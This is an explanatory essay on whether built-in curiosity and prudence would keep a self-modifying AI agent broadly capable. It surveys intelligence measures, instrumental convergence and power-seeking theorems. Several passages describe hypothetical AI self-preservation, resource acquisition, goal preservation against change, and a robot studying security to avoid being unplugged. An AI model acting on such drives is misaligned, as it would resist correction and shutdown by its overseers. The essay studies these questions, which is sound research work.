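# Can curiosity and prudence keep an artificial agent generally intelligent?

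## What is being proposed, and what do its terms mean?

An artificial agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and pursues goals. It is generally intelligent if it can achieve many different goals in many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. Keeping this ability is a separate problem from acquiring it, because an agent that can learn, plan and alter its own program can make itself narrower as well as more capable.

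One proposed safeguard is to give the agent motives, chiefly curiosity and prudence, that keep it seeking broad capability as its power grows. Curiosity should keep the agent acquiring abilities, prudence should stop it from discarding them or getting itself destroyed, and other sub-goals should cover whatever these two leave out. No single text sets out the proposal in this form, but Goertzel (2021) makes a related one in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*. He argues that engineers should not build real-world general intelligences to maximise one quantity, and that early systems should pursue several objectives at once, including growth (the creation of new patterns), joy (which he defines as the persistence of patterns over time), survival and safety for humans. Growth is close to the intended result of curiosity, and survival to that of prudence. Goertzel also concedes that nobody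 yet understands well how such objectives interact.

The safeguard has four kinds of loss to prevent:

- **The agent stops learning.** It keeps its present skills and meets every new problem with them.
- **The agent specialises.** It settles into a niche and sheds what the niche does not require. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
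- **The agent rewrites itself into something narrower.** In the extreme case that Bostrom mentions, a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. A duller case is an agent that removes a component because the component costs more to run than it seems to be worth.
- **The agent perishes.** It destroys itself, or walks into something that destroys it.

On its rock, the sea squirt has little use for complex information processing, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain, so losing that tissue is not a malfunction. An artificial agent could likewise have sound reasons, given its goals, to stop learning, specialise or simplify itself. Making it more intelligent may therefore not solve the problem.

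### General intelligence and how to measure it

Researchers disagree about what general intelligence is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares recent definitions and concludes that they measure different things. Some are based on task performance, some on how a system's profile of abilities compares with that of a well-educated adult, and some on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another. Aguilera Briones did the scoring for the comparison, and it has not yet been independently checked, but the differences are clear from the definitions themselves.

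The definition with the most developed mathematics comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed definitions from psychology and distilled them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

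- π (pi) is the agent. The formula treats it as a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Since the environment determines when rewards arrive, it also determines the goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, on the condition that the total reward an environment pays out never exceeds 1.
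- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by adding up how well it does in every computable environment, counting simple environments more heavily than complicated ones. The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favored simple environments to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

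The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it earns reward in chess and almost nowhere else. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions earned reward after which observations, and acts at random one time in ten, scores higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is an idealised agent that plans over every computable environment, weighting each by its probability, and no real computer could run it.

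The formula is much less useful for measuring real systems. Nobody can compute K exactly, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The weighting is also disputable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters for an agent that is losing breadth, because an environment whose shortest description takes 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^(−1000). The agent could lose all its competence there and Υ would hardly change.

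Goertzel's partial repair is to let the evaluator choose the weights on environments and goals, and to measure breadth separately, as the entropy (roughly, the evenness) of an agent's competence across contexts. Suppose four contexts count equally. An agent that scores 0.25 in each has the same total as an agent that scores 1 in one context and 0 in the rest, but its breadth is 2 bits and the specialist's is 0. An agent that is equally bad in all four also gets 2 bits, so staying general has to mean keeping both breadth and the level of competence.

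Neither measure was designed to track an agent whose program changes. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent is a fixed rule that nothing in the environment can damage or edit. To tell whether an agent has become less general, one has to take its memory and program at two moments and compare how the two versions would perform across the same range of environments.

That comparison should include environments the agent has never seen, because an agent with many skills can look capable even if it learns new ones poorly or has stopped learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, regardless of how well it generalises. The paper therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that if the rules of chess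 changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

### Final goals, sub-goals and motives

Here, saying that an artificial agent wants something means that its way of choosing actions favours outcomes with more of that thing, whether or not the agent has feelings.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental sub-goal is something it pursues only because it serves another goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) draws this distinction in nearly the same terms. For an agent whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, getting a faster processor is an instrumental sub-goal. Survival and self-improvement are the usual examples of sub-goals that would serve almost any final goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025)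 observes that research has concentrated on when such sub-goals emerge and how to limit them, and has largely not examined what kind of thing they are.

Bostrom argues that an intelligent agent will routinely change its sub-goals as it learns more, but has a reason to protect its final goals, because its future self will act on whatever goals it then has. This tendency to protect final goals is called goal preservation, and it has exceptions. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), for instance, holds that superintelligent agents could, and sometimes would, reflect on their final goals and then act on whichever goals they arrived at.

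An intrinsic motive is a built-in or learned motive that moves an agent whether or not it serves a further goal. It can be a final goal or a mere habit. For example, the table-keeping learner described above tries a random action one time in ten without valuing what it finds out. An instrumental sub-goal need not involve anything like an urge. Bostrom remarks that filing a tax return serves many human ends, yet nobody would say that people have a "drive" to do it.

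These distinctions reveal an ambiguity throughout the debate. "Curiosity is instrumentally useful" can mean that the agent seeks knowledge because it has worked out that knowledge would help it reach its goals. It can also mean that the designer makes the agent value learning as an end in itself, because the designer expects a curious agent to become more capable.

The two arrangements can produce identical behaviour for years. They differ once the expected benefit of learning to the agent's other goals no longer justifies the resources it uses. An agent that learns only as a means should then stop, while an agent that learns as an end has a reason to continue. They also differ when the agent can edit itself, because goal preservation protects a final goal, whereas a sub-goal lasts only as long as the agent calculates that it serves a final goal.

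An argument that an agent will use curiosity as a means does not establish that it will value curiosity as an end, or the reverse. The essay *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* rejects the step from needing the useful behaviour to enjoying curiosity. Bostrom also warns against assuming that a superintelligence would value scientific curiosity for its own sake, though he thinks designers might be able to build one that did. The proposal therefore needs either a demonstration that curiosity as a means is enough or a reliable way to install it as an end. Prudence, too, can be either a means or an end.

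### Curiosity and prudence

Curiosity, in ordinary terms, is a tendency to seek information or new skills beyond what the present task requires. An engineer who has read the manual her job requires shows curiosity if she goes on to read about machines she will probably never operate. Researchers have defined several formal measures of curiosity, which reward quite different behaviour.

A curious agent gives up reward while it explores. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the explorer has earned 36 against the other's 90, and it does not catch up until cycle 640. An agent that values each cycle 5% less than the one before looks only about 20 cycles ahead. It would value the explorer's plan at about 0.21 per cycle, against 0.9 for the alternative,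 so it would never start exploring. The example also favours exploration, since it guarantees that there is something better to find.

Prudence is a tendency to protect one's future prospects by avoiding irreversible loss and poorly understood risks. It differs from fear, which is a response to a threat that the agent has already noticed. Prudence also operates when no threat is in sight, as when someone makes a routine backup. Fear can lead to imprudent acts, such as wiping a memory to keep it from an intruder.

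Prudence differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of uncertain outcomes as such. A risk-averse agent may take a certain $50 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A prudent agent can accept that gamble if losing leaves it free to play again, but it avoids a gamble with a small chance of ruin, even when the average return is excellent.

Philosophers also use "prudence" to mean equal concern for all parts of one's own future. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's description of an imaginary hedonist who has this concern, except that he does not care about pain or pleasure on any future Tuesday. Bostrom argues that such a person could still be extremely good at prediction and planning, so intelligence alone does not ensure concern for the future. Equal concern is not enough for prudence in the sense relevant here, because a person could care equally about every day of his life and still stake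 his whole life on one throw of the dice.

Even a prudent agent can miss a danger that comes without warning. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note in each of the first twelve rounds, but in the thirteenth the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive. A prudent player could at most wonder why a stranger is giving money away.

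### Self-modification, and an example

Self-modification is any change that an agent makes to its program, goals or learning process, or to those of a successor it builds. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile actuators can in principle do this, for example by editing its source code.

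Imagine a research agent whose task is to design better battery materials. It has 100 hours of computing time a day. It spends 80 of them on the task, 15 on learning things for which it has no present use, such as protein chemistry, and 5 on checking proposed changes to itself before it adopts them. The figures are arbitrary, and the agent may alter the split. Its storage is limited, and it may delete skills that it does not use. It could modify itself in four ways:

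- **Its policy**, the rule by which it chooses actions. It could rewrite its schedule so that the 15 hours of learning go to batteries.
- **Its goals.** If its designers made learning an end for it, it could remove that end. Bostrom notes that an agent may have reason to discard part of its goals when storing or processing that part costs more than it is likely to be worth.
- **Its learning process.** It could swap its general learning method for a faster one that works only on crystal structures. Its results would improve at once, and its ability to learn anything else would be gone.
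- **A successor.** It could build a new agent and hand over the laboratory. Its own program would stay exactly as it was, and from then on everything would depend on what it had built.

Keeping an agent's goals fixed would not guarantee that it stays generally intelligent. Goertzel argues that a design called GOLEM may preserve a system's initial goals while its general intelligence grows. In one version, the component that evaluates goals can never change. But a research agent that never stopped pursuing better batteries could still lose every skill that battery research doesn't require.

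Suppose that an agent has not used its knowledge of protein chemistry for a year, and that deleting it would speed up the agent's main task. If the agent could relearn the subject in a week from public data, it would lose little by deleting it. If the data no longer exist, the deletion is permanent, and prudence is a reason to keep the skill even though the agent cannot name an occasion on which it would need it. Curiosity is a less dependable safeguard than it seems, because an agent that values the process of learning, rather than having learned, might delete the skill in order to learn it again.

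## Would an agent with almost any goal want to stay broadly capable?

If broad capability serves almost any final goal, an intelligent agent has its own reason to keep it, and designers might not need to install curiosity or prudence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that self-improving systems would show four "drives":

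- **Efficiency:** getting more out of the resources the system already has.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding destruction, since a destroyed system can't pursue its goal.
- **Acquisition:** obtaining more space, time, matter and energy.
- **Creativity:** finding new sub-goals that would serve the system's existing goal.

Creativity comes closest to curiosity. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

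### From useful to wanted

Applied to broad capability, the argument has five steps:

1. The agent has a final goal, and its future actions will affect how well it achieves that goal.
2. Better reasoning, more knowledge and more skills would improve those actions.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to realise this.
4. The benefit is larger than the cost.
5. The agent therefore acquires these abilities and keeps the ones it has.

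Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a reason to expect a large benefit from self-improvement. Changes to software last, so an agent that speeds up its algorithms or its learning performs better from then on. But he speaks of faster learning "within its domain", and his example is a chess-playing robot. That robot has a reason to study anything that helps it play more chess, which might include computer security if somebody wants to unplug it, but no obvious reason to study unrelated subjects such as protein chemistry.

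The efficiency drive can even work against breadth. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, derives a "resource balance principle" from it: a system should move space and computing power between its parts until a little more of either would help every part equally. For memory, he says this means the system should store a potentially lifesaving fact about tigers in full, compress less important memories, merge even less important ones into a rough summary, and forget the least useful. An agent that follows this rule will delete skills whenever the space is more useful for something else.

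Bostrom developed the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain objectives because these would improve their chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Cognitive enhancement is the most relevant here, but Bostrom qualifies it heavily. For example, an agent may have little need for knowledge if it has reliable expert advice, and it loses little by holding beliefs that break the rules of probability if it never bets. He expects an agent to value cognitive enhancement very highly in one special case, where its goals are almost unbounded and it has a chance to become the first superintelligence and shape the future to suit them.

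The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that something is useful to an agent to the claim that the agent would pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these claims need separate defences. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He is writing about whether AI systems would seize power from humans, which is far more dramatic than maintaining a skill, but step 4 has the same gap. An agent may recognise that a skill slightly improves its prospects and still have a better use for the storage the skill requires.

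### Why shared subtasks matter

Another argument ties convergence to the possibility of general intelligence. It starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable task. Even skill at arithmetic gives no advantage on this average, because for every conceivable test in which a correct sum earns a point, there is another in which it loses one, and the two cancel out.

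Many real tasks break down into the same smaller tasks, such as recognising objects, doing sums or earning money, so they don't cancel out like this. If every goal needed its own method, there would be nothing general to learn, and general intelligence would not exist in any meaningful sense. On this view, these shared subtasks make general intelligence possible and also explain why agents with different final goals pursue similar sub-goals. An agent that discarded its general abilities would usually lose abilities it needs for its own goal.

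One objection is that general intelligence depends on the world's simplicity rather than on overlap between goals. Factoring large numbers and winning at Go have little in common, yet on both tasks a learner that tries simple hypotheses first should beat one that samples programs at random. A possible reply is that a program that recognises which task it faces, and then runs a specialised method, would do better still. This reply defends the argument but weakens the case for breadth, because it implies that an agent with a short, known list of tasks does best as a collection of specialised methods.

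An agent may also need only a limited amount of a useful resource. Developing a new material takes experiments and computing time, and more of both would make success slightly more likely, but it doesn't require a planet-sized laboratory. Similarly, shared subtasks give an agent a reason to keep a common core of learning, planning and prediction, but a much weaker reason to keep every rarely used skill.

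### Empowerment and the option-keeping theorems

Two pieces of mathematics make the idea of "being able to do many things" more precise. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its future states, as the agent's own sensors register them:

Empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, S is the state it senses afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If the effects of actions are certain, an agent that can bring about eight distinguishable states has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one that can bring about only one state has an empowerment of 0. Empowerment is also 0 if eight states are possible but chance alone determines which one occurs, whatever the agent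 does.

An agent that maximises empowerment can balance a pole on a cart without anyone specifying that task. Losing a skill could reduce empowerment by putting some states out of reach. But empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not how valuable they are. Practical versions also cover only a limited number of steps, so a skill that becomes useful only after that adds nothing to the agent's measured empowerment.

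Empowerment is an intrinsic motive that a designer has to build in. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked instead whether agents that simply maximise reward would tend to keep their options open. They defined an agent's power in a state s as follows:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state.
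- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about later rewards.
- V* is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect starting from s.
- E means the average over many possible reward functions.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

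Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state gets only that state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state can choose the one with the higher reward, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

Turner and colleagues then consider an agent choosing between going left and going right. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, with the states relabelled, plus at least one useful extra, and that no other route leads to either side. If a reward function makes going left best, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right best. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a matching one that favours right, and additional reward functions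 can favour right without a match on the left. In this sense, most reward functions favour the side with more options.

A related theorem shows that very patient agents, which maximise average reward over an unlimited future, tend to avoid any single state they can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to one final screen while surviving leaves thousands of outcomes open, so staying alive is the better choice under most reward functions.

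These results assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it acts optimally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the optimality assumption by extending the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose behaviour can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. The theorems also apply only to environments with certain symmetries, and they give every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random.

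Thorstad makes a sharper objection to counting options. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most reward functions would now favour entering Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then the number of options would not be what matters. He adds that an agent maximises the values it has, so facts about rearranged versions of those values are of little help in predicting what it will do.

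The theorems show even less about whether an agent will maintain its abilities. The observer is uncertain about the agent's goal, but the agent acts as if it knows its reward function. If the effects of its actions are certain, it would lose nothing if every option it didn't intend to use disappeared. The model also has no forgetting and no penalty for storing skills, so the agent stays competent without having to maintain its abilities.

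*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general argument that helps explain why upkeep matters. It describes an agent's options as a set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over final outcomes. If one choice preserves every lottery that another offers and adds more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Free information fits this pattern because the agent can ignore what it learns and so loses no options. Tarsney applies the same reasoning to cognitive improvements that let an agent extract more from the evidence it already has.

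Counting options can mislead when neither choice preserves all the lotteries of the other. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Down offers more options, but up is better for any agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down is better for any with the opposite preference. An agent with random goals is therefore equally likely to go either way.

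Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs, and he proves that no measure of power that holds for agents in general can rank every pair of options. An agent that deletes its knowledge of protein chemistry loses some possibilities but frees storage that opens others. Without knowing the agent's goal, we often can't say which choice leaves it more powerful. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) reaches a firmer conclusion about resources, which in its model only add to what an agent can do. It shows that agents have reason to take a "cheap lunch", meaning resources that return at least as much as they took to get, such as solar panels that generate the energy used to make them. A skill that uses resources every week and is never needed isn't a cheap lunch, because it returns nothing.

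### Four hard cases

A short horizon removes much of the reason to stay capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" and points out that survival helps a coffee-fetching agent only until the coffee arrives. Likewise, an agent that will make three trips should not learn a shortcut that takes five minutes to learn and saves one minute per trip. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that cares only about the next reward has no general tendency to prefer choices that lead to more options.

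An agent that has finished its task may still have reason to keep some of its abilities. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and keep acquiring resources for more checks. Each check would add less confidence than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do. It would therefore have a reason to remain good at inspecting and guarding paperclips, but very little reason to remain good at anything else. If its goal also included even a modest penalty for using resources, it would eventually stop.

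In a fully known world, an agent that wants knowledge only as a means has no reason to keep learning, since information that can't change its decisions is no use to it. It may still need many skills, but it can work out which ones its plan requires and delete the rest, including the ability to learn. Few real environments are this predictable, but an agent could make the same choice if it were confident enough, even mistakenly, that surprises are rare.

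Finally, Bostrom imagines a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* similarly lists being as unintelligent as possible and using as few resources as possible among the goals that would limit an AI's growth. An agent that wanted to be stupid might need its intelligence for a while, to make sure that nobody restored it afterwards, but it would still want to get rid of its broad capabilities.

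The goal of being stupid is unusual, and designers can easily avoid it. Short, finishable tasks are a much bigger problem for the claim about "almost any goal", because people routinely give machines such tasks.

### When is a skill worth keeping?

The research agent that designs battery materials shows how these considerations combine. Suppose it is deciding whether to keep its knowledge of protein chemistry, and that it measures everything in hours of computing time:

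- c is the cost of keeping the skill for one week.
- p is the probability that the agent will need the skill in a given week.
- B is the benefit of having the skill when the need arises.
- R is the cost of relearning the skill at that point.

When the need arises, an agent without the skill can either relearn it, at a loss of R, or do without it and lose B. It will choose the smaller loss, min(B, R), so its average weekly loss from lacking the skill is p × min(B, R). Keeping the skill is worthwhile if this is more than c.

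| Situation | c | p | B | R | p × min(B, R) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning is slow | 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 400 | 4 | Keep |
| Relearning is fast | 1 | 0.01 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | Delete |
| Relearning is fast, storage is cheap | 0.1 | 0.01 | 500 | 50 | 0.5 | Keep |
| Relearning is impossible | 1 | 0.01 | 500 | No limit | 5 | Keep |
| Relearning is impossible, need is rarer | 1 | 0.001 | 500 | No limit | 0.5 | Delete |

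The first two rows differ only in how quickly the agent can relearn the skill. With these numbers, the agent should delete the skill once relearning it takes less than 100 hours. The skill's benefit stops affecting the decision once the agent would lose less by relearning the skill than by doing without it. The last row shows that an agent guided only by averages will sometimes delete a skill it can never recover.

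Growing power can therefore make an agent narrower. A more capable agent usually learns faster, which lowers R, and may also control its surroundings better, which lowers p. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with no rivals would lose some of today's reasons for developing technology, such as arms races. It could likewise lose its reason to keep skills it needs only to compete. Power can also have the opposite effect if it reduces the resources needed for storage, as in the third row, or leads the agent into more ambitious projects where it needs unfamiliar skills more often. The outcome depends on which of these changes is largest.

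An agent can save time by deleting skills if it keeps the ability to relearn them. Suppose it has 100 skills like the one in the second row. Keeping them all takes 100 hours a week. If it deletes them all, it will need one a week on average and spend 50 hours relearning it, so deletion saves 50 hours a week.

Before the deletion, an agent that lost its general learning method would lose 50 hours a week, because it would have to go back to storing all 100 skills. After the deletion, it would lose 450 hours a week, because each time it needed a skill, it would miss the full 500-hour benefit instead of spending 50 hours relearning the skill. The fewer skills the agent holds, the stronger its reason to protect its learning method and the data it learns from, as long as it still expects to need the skills it lacks.

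The calculation assumes that the agent needs the skills at separate times. If one event made all 100 skills necessary in the same week, relearning them would take 5,000 hours, but the agent has only 700 hours of computing time a week.

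## Must curiosity be wanted for its own sake?

An agent can decide whether to learn something new much as it decides whether to keep a skill, by weighing the expected benefit against the resources required. Decision theorists call that benefit the value of information, meaning how much an agent can expect a decision to improve if it learns something before making it. An agent that could estimate this value accurately would learn whenever the benefit justified the resources, and would seem not to need curiosity.

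Suppose option A gives a reward of 10, and option B gives either 0 or 18 with equal chances. B gives 9 on average, so an agent that knows nothing more will take A and get 10. If it finds out in advance what B will give, it can take B when the reward is 18 and A when it is 0, for an average of 14. That information is worth 4, so the agent should give up as much as 4 to get it.

An unreliable test is worth less than a perfect one. If a test of B is right 80% of the time, an agent that follows it gets 12.2 on average, so the test is worth the 2.2 it adds to the 10 from A. If A gave 20 instead of 10, even a perfect test would be worth nothing, because the agent would choose A whatever the result.

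The value also depends on how often the agent can use the answer. Suppose it will choose ten times, B yields the same amount each time, and the agent can learn that amount only by trying B. Its first choice then yields 9 on average instead of 10, but each of the other nine yields 14 on average instead of 10, for an average overall gain of 35. If the agent had only one choice to make, it should not try B.

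Suppose a designer makes the agent curious by adding a bonus of 3 to its reward for every question it answers. If the answer about B costs 6, the agent values it at 4 + 3 = 7 and buys it, although its earnings from the task fall by 2. If A pays 20, the answer is useless, but the agent will still pay up to 3 for it. Given an endless supply of trivial questions at a price of 2 each, it could keep answering them and never return to the task.

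The bonus can also help when the agent undervalues an answer. If the agent thinks the answer is worth only 1 and the price is 3, then without the bonus it will refuse to buy and miss a net gain of 1. The dispute over whether an agent should want to learn for its own sake is therefore largely about how well agents can judge the value of things they don't yet know.

### The behaviour without the motive

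*A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, distinguishes three things that people call curiosity. The first is an end that they enjoy and care about for its own sake. The second is a drive that evolved because it led humans to behave in useful ways. The third is the useful behaviour itself, which consists of noticing surprises and points of confusion and concentrating on them until one finds an explanation that helps in deciding how to act.

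Soares accepts that an AI capable of difficult tasks will probably need to behave curiously, but he thinks it may have neither a drive to do so nor any fondness for learning. He compares curiosity with survival. An AI that fetches coffee need not fear death to reject any plan that involves walking in front of trucks. He doesn't rule out an AI developing something like a human drive.

One objection is that some discoveries seem impossible to plan for, as when someone notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply that a mind can take an interest in the unknown without delighting in discovery. It could study past cases in which idle investigation led to something valuable and set aside resources for more of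 it. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and adjust this policy as the results come in. If one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 5,000, digging is worth 5 per patch on average, even though the agent has no reason to expect anything under a particular one.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that human curiosity is a poor guide to useful knowledge. People were long satisfied that an angry Thor caused lightning, and many students find the real explanation dull although it is far more useful. Evolution works too slowly to have tuned curiosity to modern science, whereas a superintelligence could quickly revise its estimates of which knowledge is useful.

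They also suggest that an AI that starts out with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation. Whatever the AI wants, its resources are limited, and useless puzzles would take time away from its goals. An AI without the drive would have no reason to add it. They compare adding it to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open car doors when you need to, and the pill might leave you opening and closing them without going anywhere.

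Yudkowsky and Soares consider this outcome likely but not certain. They say that an AI rewarded for exploring early in its training might develop its own exploratory instincts and desires, although these would probably not resemble human curiosity.

The replacement argument applies to a drive that an agent has but doesn't value for its own sake. It is much weaker for an agent that values learning as an end, because such an agent would want to preserve that goal and so has a reason to refuse the change. The If Anyone Builds It supplement gives the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It won't make itself seek happiness instead, even though it correctly predicts that it would be glad of the change afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares leave room for an AI to refuse to give up curiosity for a similar reason, since they expect pressure towards efficiency only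 where an AI has no preference for its old way of learning. A designer who wants curiosity to last would therefore have to make the agent value it, because a habit or rule of thumb would not be enough.

### An explorer that stops for good

An agent that learns only as a means to other goals may explore on an enormous scale and still eventually stop exploring. In the textbook example, an agent has a limited number of pulls on a row of levers that pay different amounts. It has to divide its pulls between exploration (trying new levers) and exploitation (returning to the best one it has found).

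Suppose each lever always pays the same amount, and the amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that has 100 pulls, and must decide in advance how many levers to try, should try 13 and then stay with the best. With 10,000 pulls, it should try 140. That is more than ten times as much exploration, but it takes up only 1.4% of the pulls instead of 13%, and afterwards the agent never tries a new lever.

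Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It can't calculate the best recipe in advance, so it spends its first million years, and the resources of one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without repeating any. Once it expects to gain almost nothing from further trials, it switches all at once, turning the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found and eating only that kind until the end of time.

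The research is well worth the resources it uses. Making every later cheesecake just 1% better would be worth about as much as ten million extra galaxies of the old cheesecake. The cheesecake eater also investigates every technology that has the slightest chance of helping, so it doesn't stop out of ignorance. It knows that a human would find its life boring, but avoiding boredom isn't one of its goals.

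After the switch, the eater has no more reason to keep its ability to learn than the agent in a fully known world, which is a problem if it should stay generally intelligent. The example assumes that the eater's tastes are stable and that nothing important in its surroundings will change. If ingredients could run out or a rival could turn up, it should stay able to investigate such things, but only as far as the risk justified the effort. The example is deliberately simple, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect real AIs to care only about cheesecake. But some idealised agents that plan by calculation also provably stop exploring.

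### Why calculation may not be enough

Calculating the value of information can take more resources than the information is worth, in which case the agent would do better to guess. The textbook method adds up the benefits of each possible answer, so the agent has to work out what it would do for every possible set of answers. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 such sets, and twenty have more than a million.

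A limited agent therefore needs a shortcut, such as a habit of examining whatever surprises it. But the agent doesn't have to value the shortcut for its own sake. It can use the shortcut because it has worked so far, and drop it when it stops working.

Unforeseen benefits are a bigger problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's passionless investigator relies on a record of past discoveries, which somebody had to make. An agent that expects nothing useful from odd patches of dirt never digs there, so it never finds out that it was wrong. In the example above, the agent that thinks the answer is worth 1 will refuse to give up 3 for it every time, so it will never correct its estimate. With the bonus, it would get a few answers, notice that they were worth 4 on average, and raise its estimate.

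A commenter on *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* grants that a superintelligence can plan its way to curious behaviour, but asks "how do you get there?" Curiosity gives a learning system extra reward signals, so it can improve its skills and its model of the world through free play. Steven Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, likewise lists an innate drive for curiosity among the things plausibly essential for general intelligence.

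A stronger version of this view holds that no machine is likely to reach general intelligence without a drive for curiosity or for empowerment (control over future states). Unlike a video game, the real world rarely provides a running score, so an agent that relies on distant rewards has almost nothing to learn from until they arrive. It can pursue information and influence from the start, and both are useful for nearly every long-term goal.

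Even if this is true of early training, the motive may not have to last. Once an agent understands why learning is useful, it may learn for that reason, much as a person will finish a boring book because she needs what is in it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, didn't need a built-in drive to protect its queen, because it could learn from experience when losing the queen was a mistake. The analogy is limited because losing a queen usually affects the result of the same game, while the benefit of learning something may not appear for years.

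Another disagreement is about where curiosity would lead. Left to itself, a curious machine might study the colours of pebbles forever, or the endlessly complicated patterns that some very simple programs produce. One suggested remedy is to add a drive to pay attention to people. Supporters of empowerment reply that an agent seeking influence over the world would pay attention to people and technology anyway.

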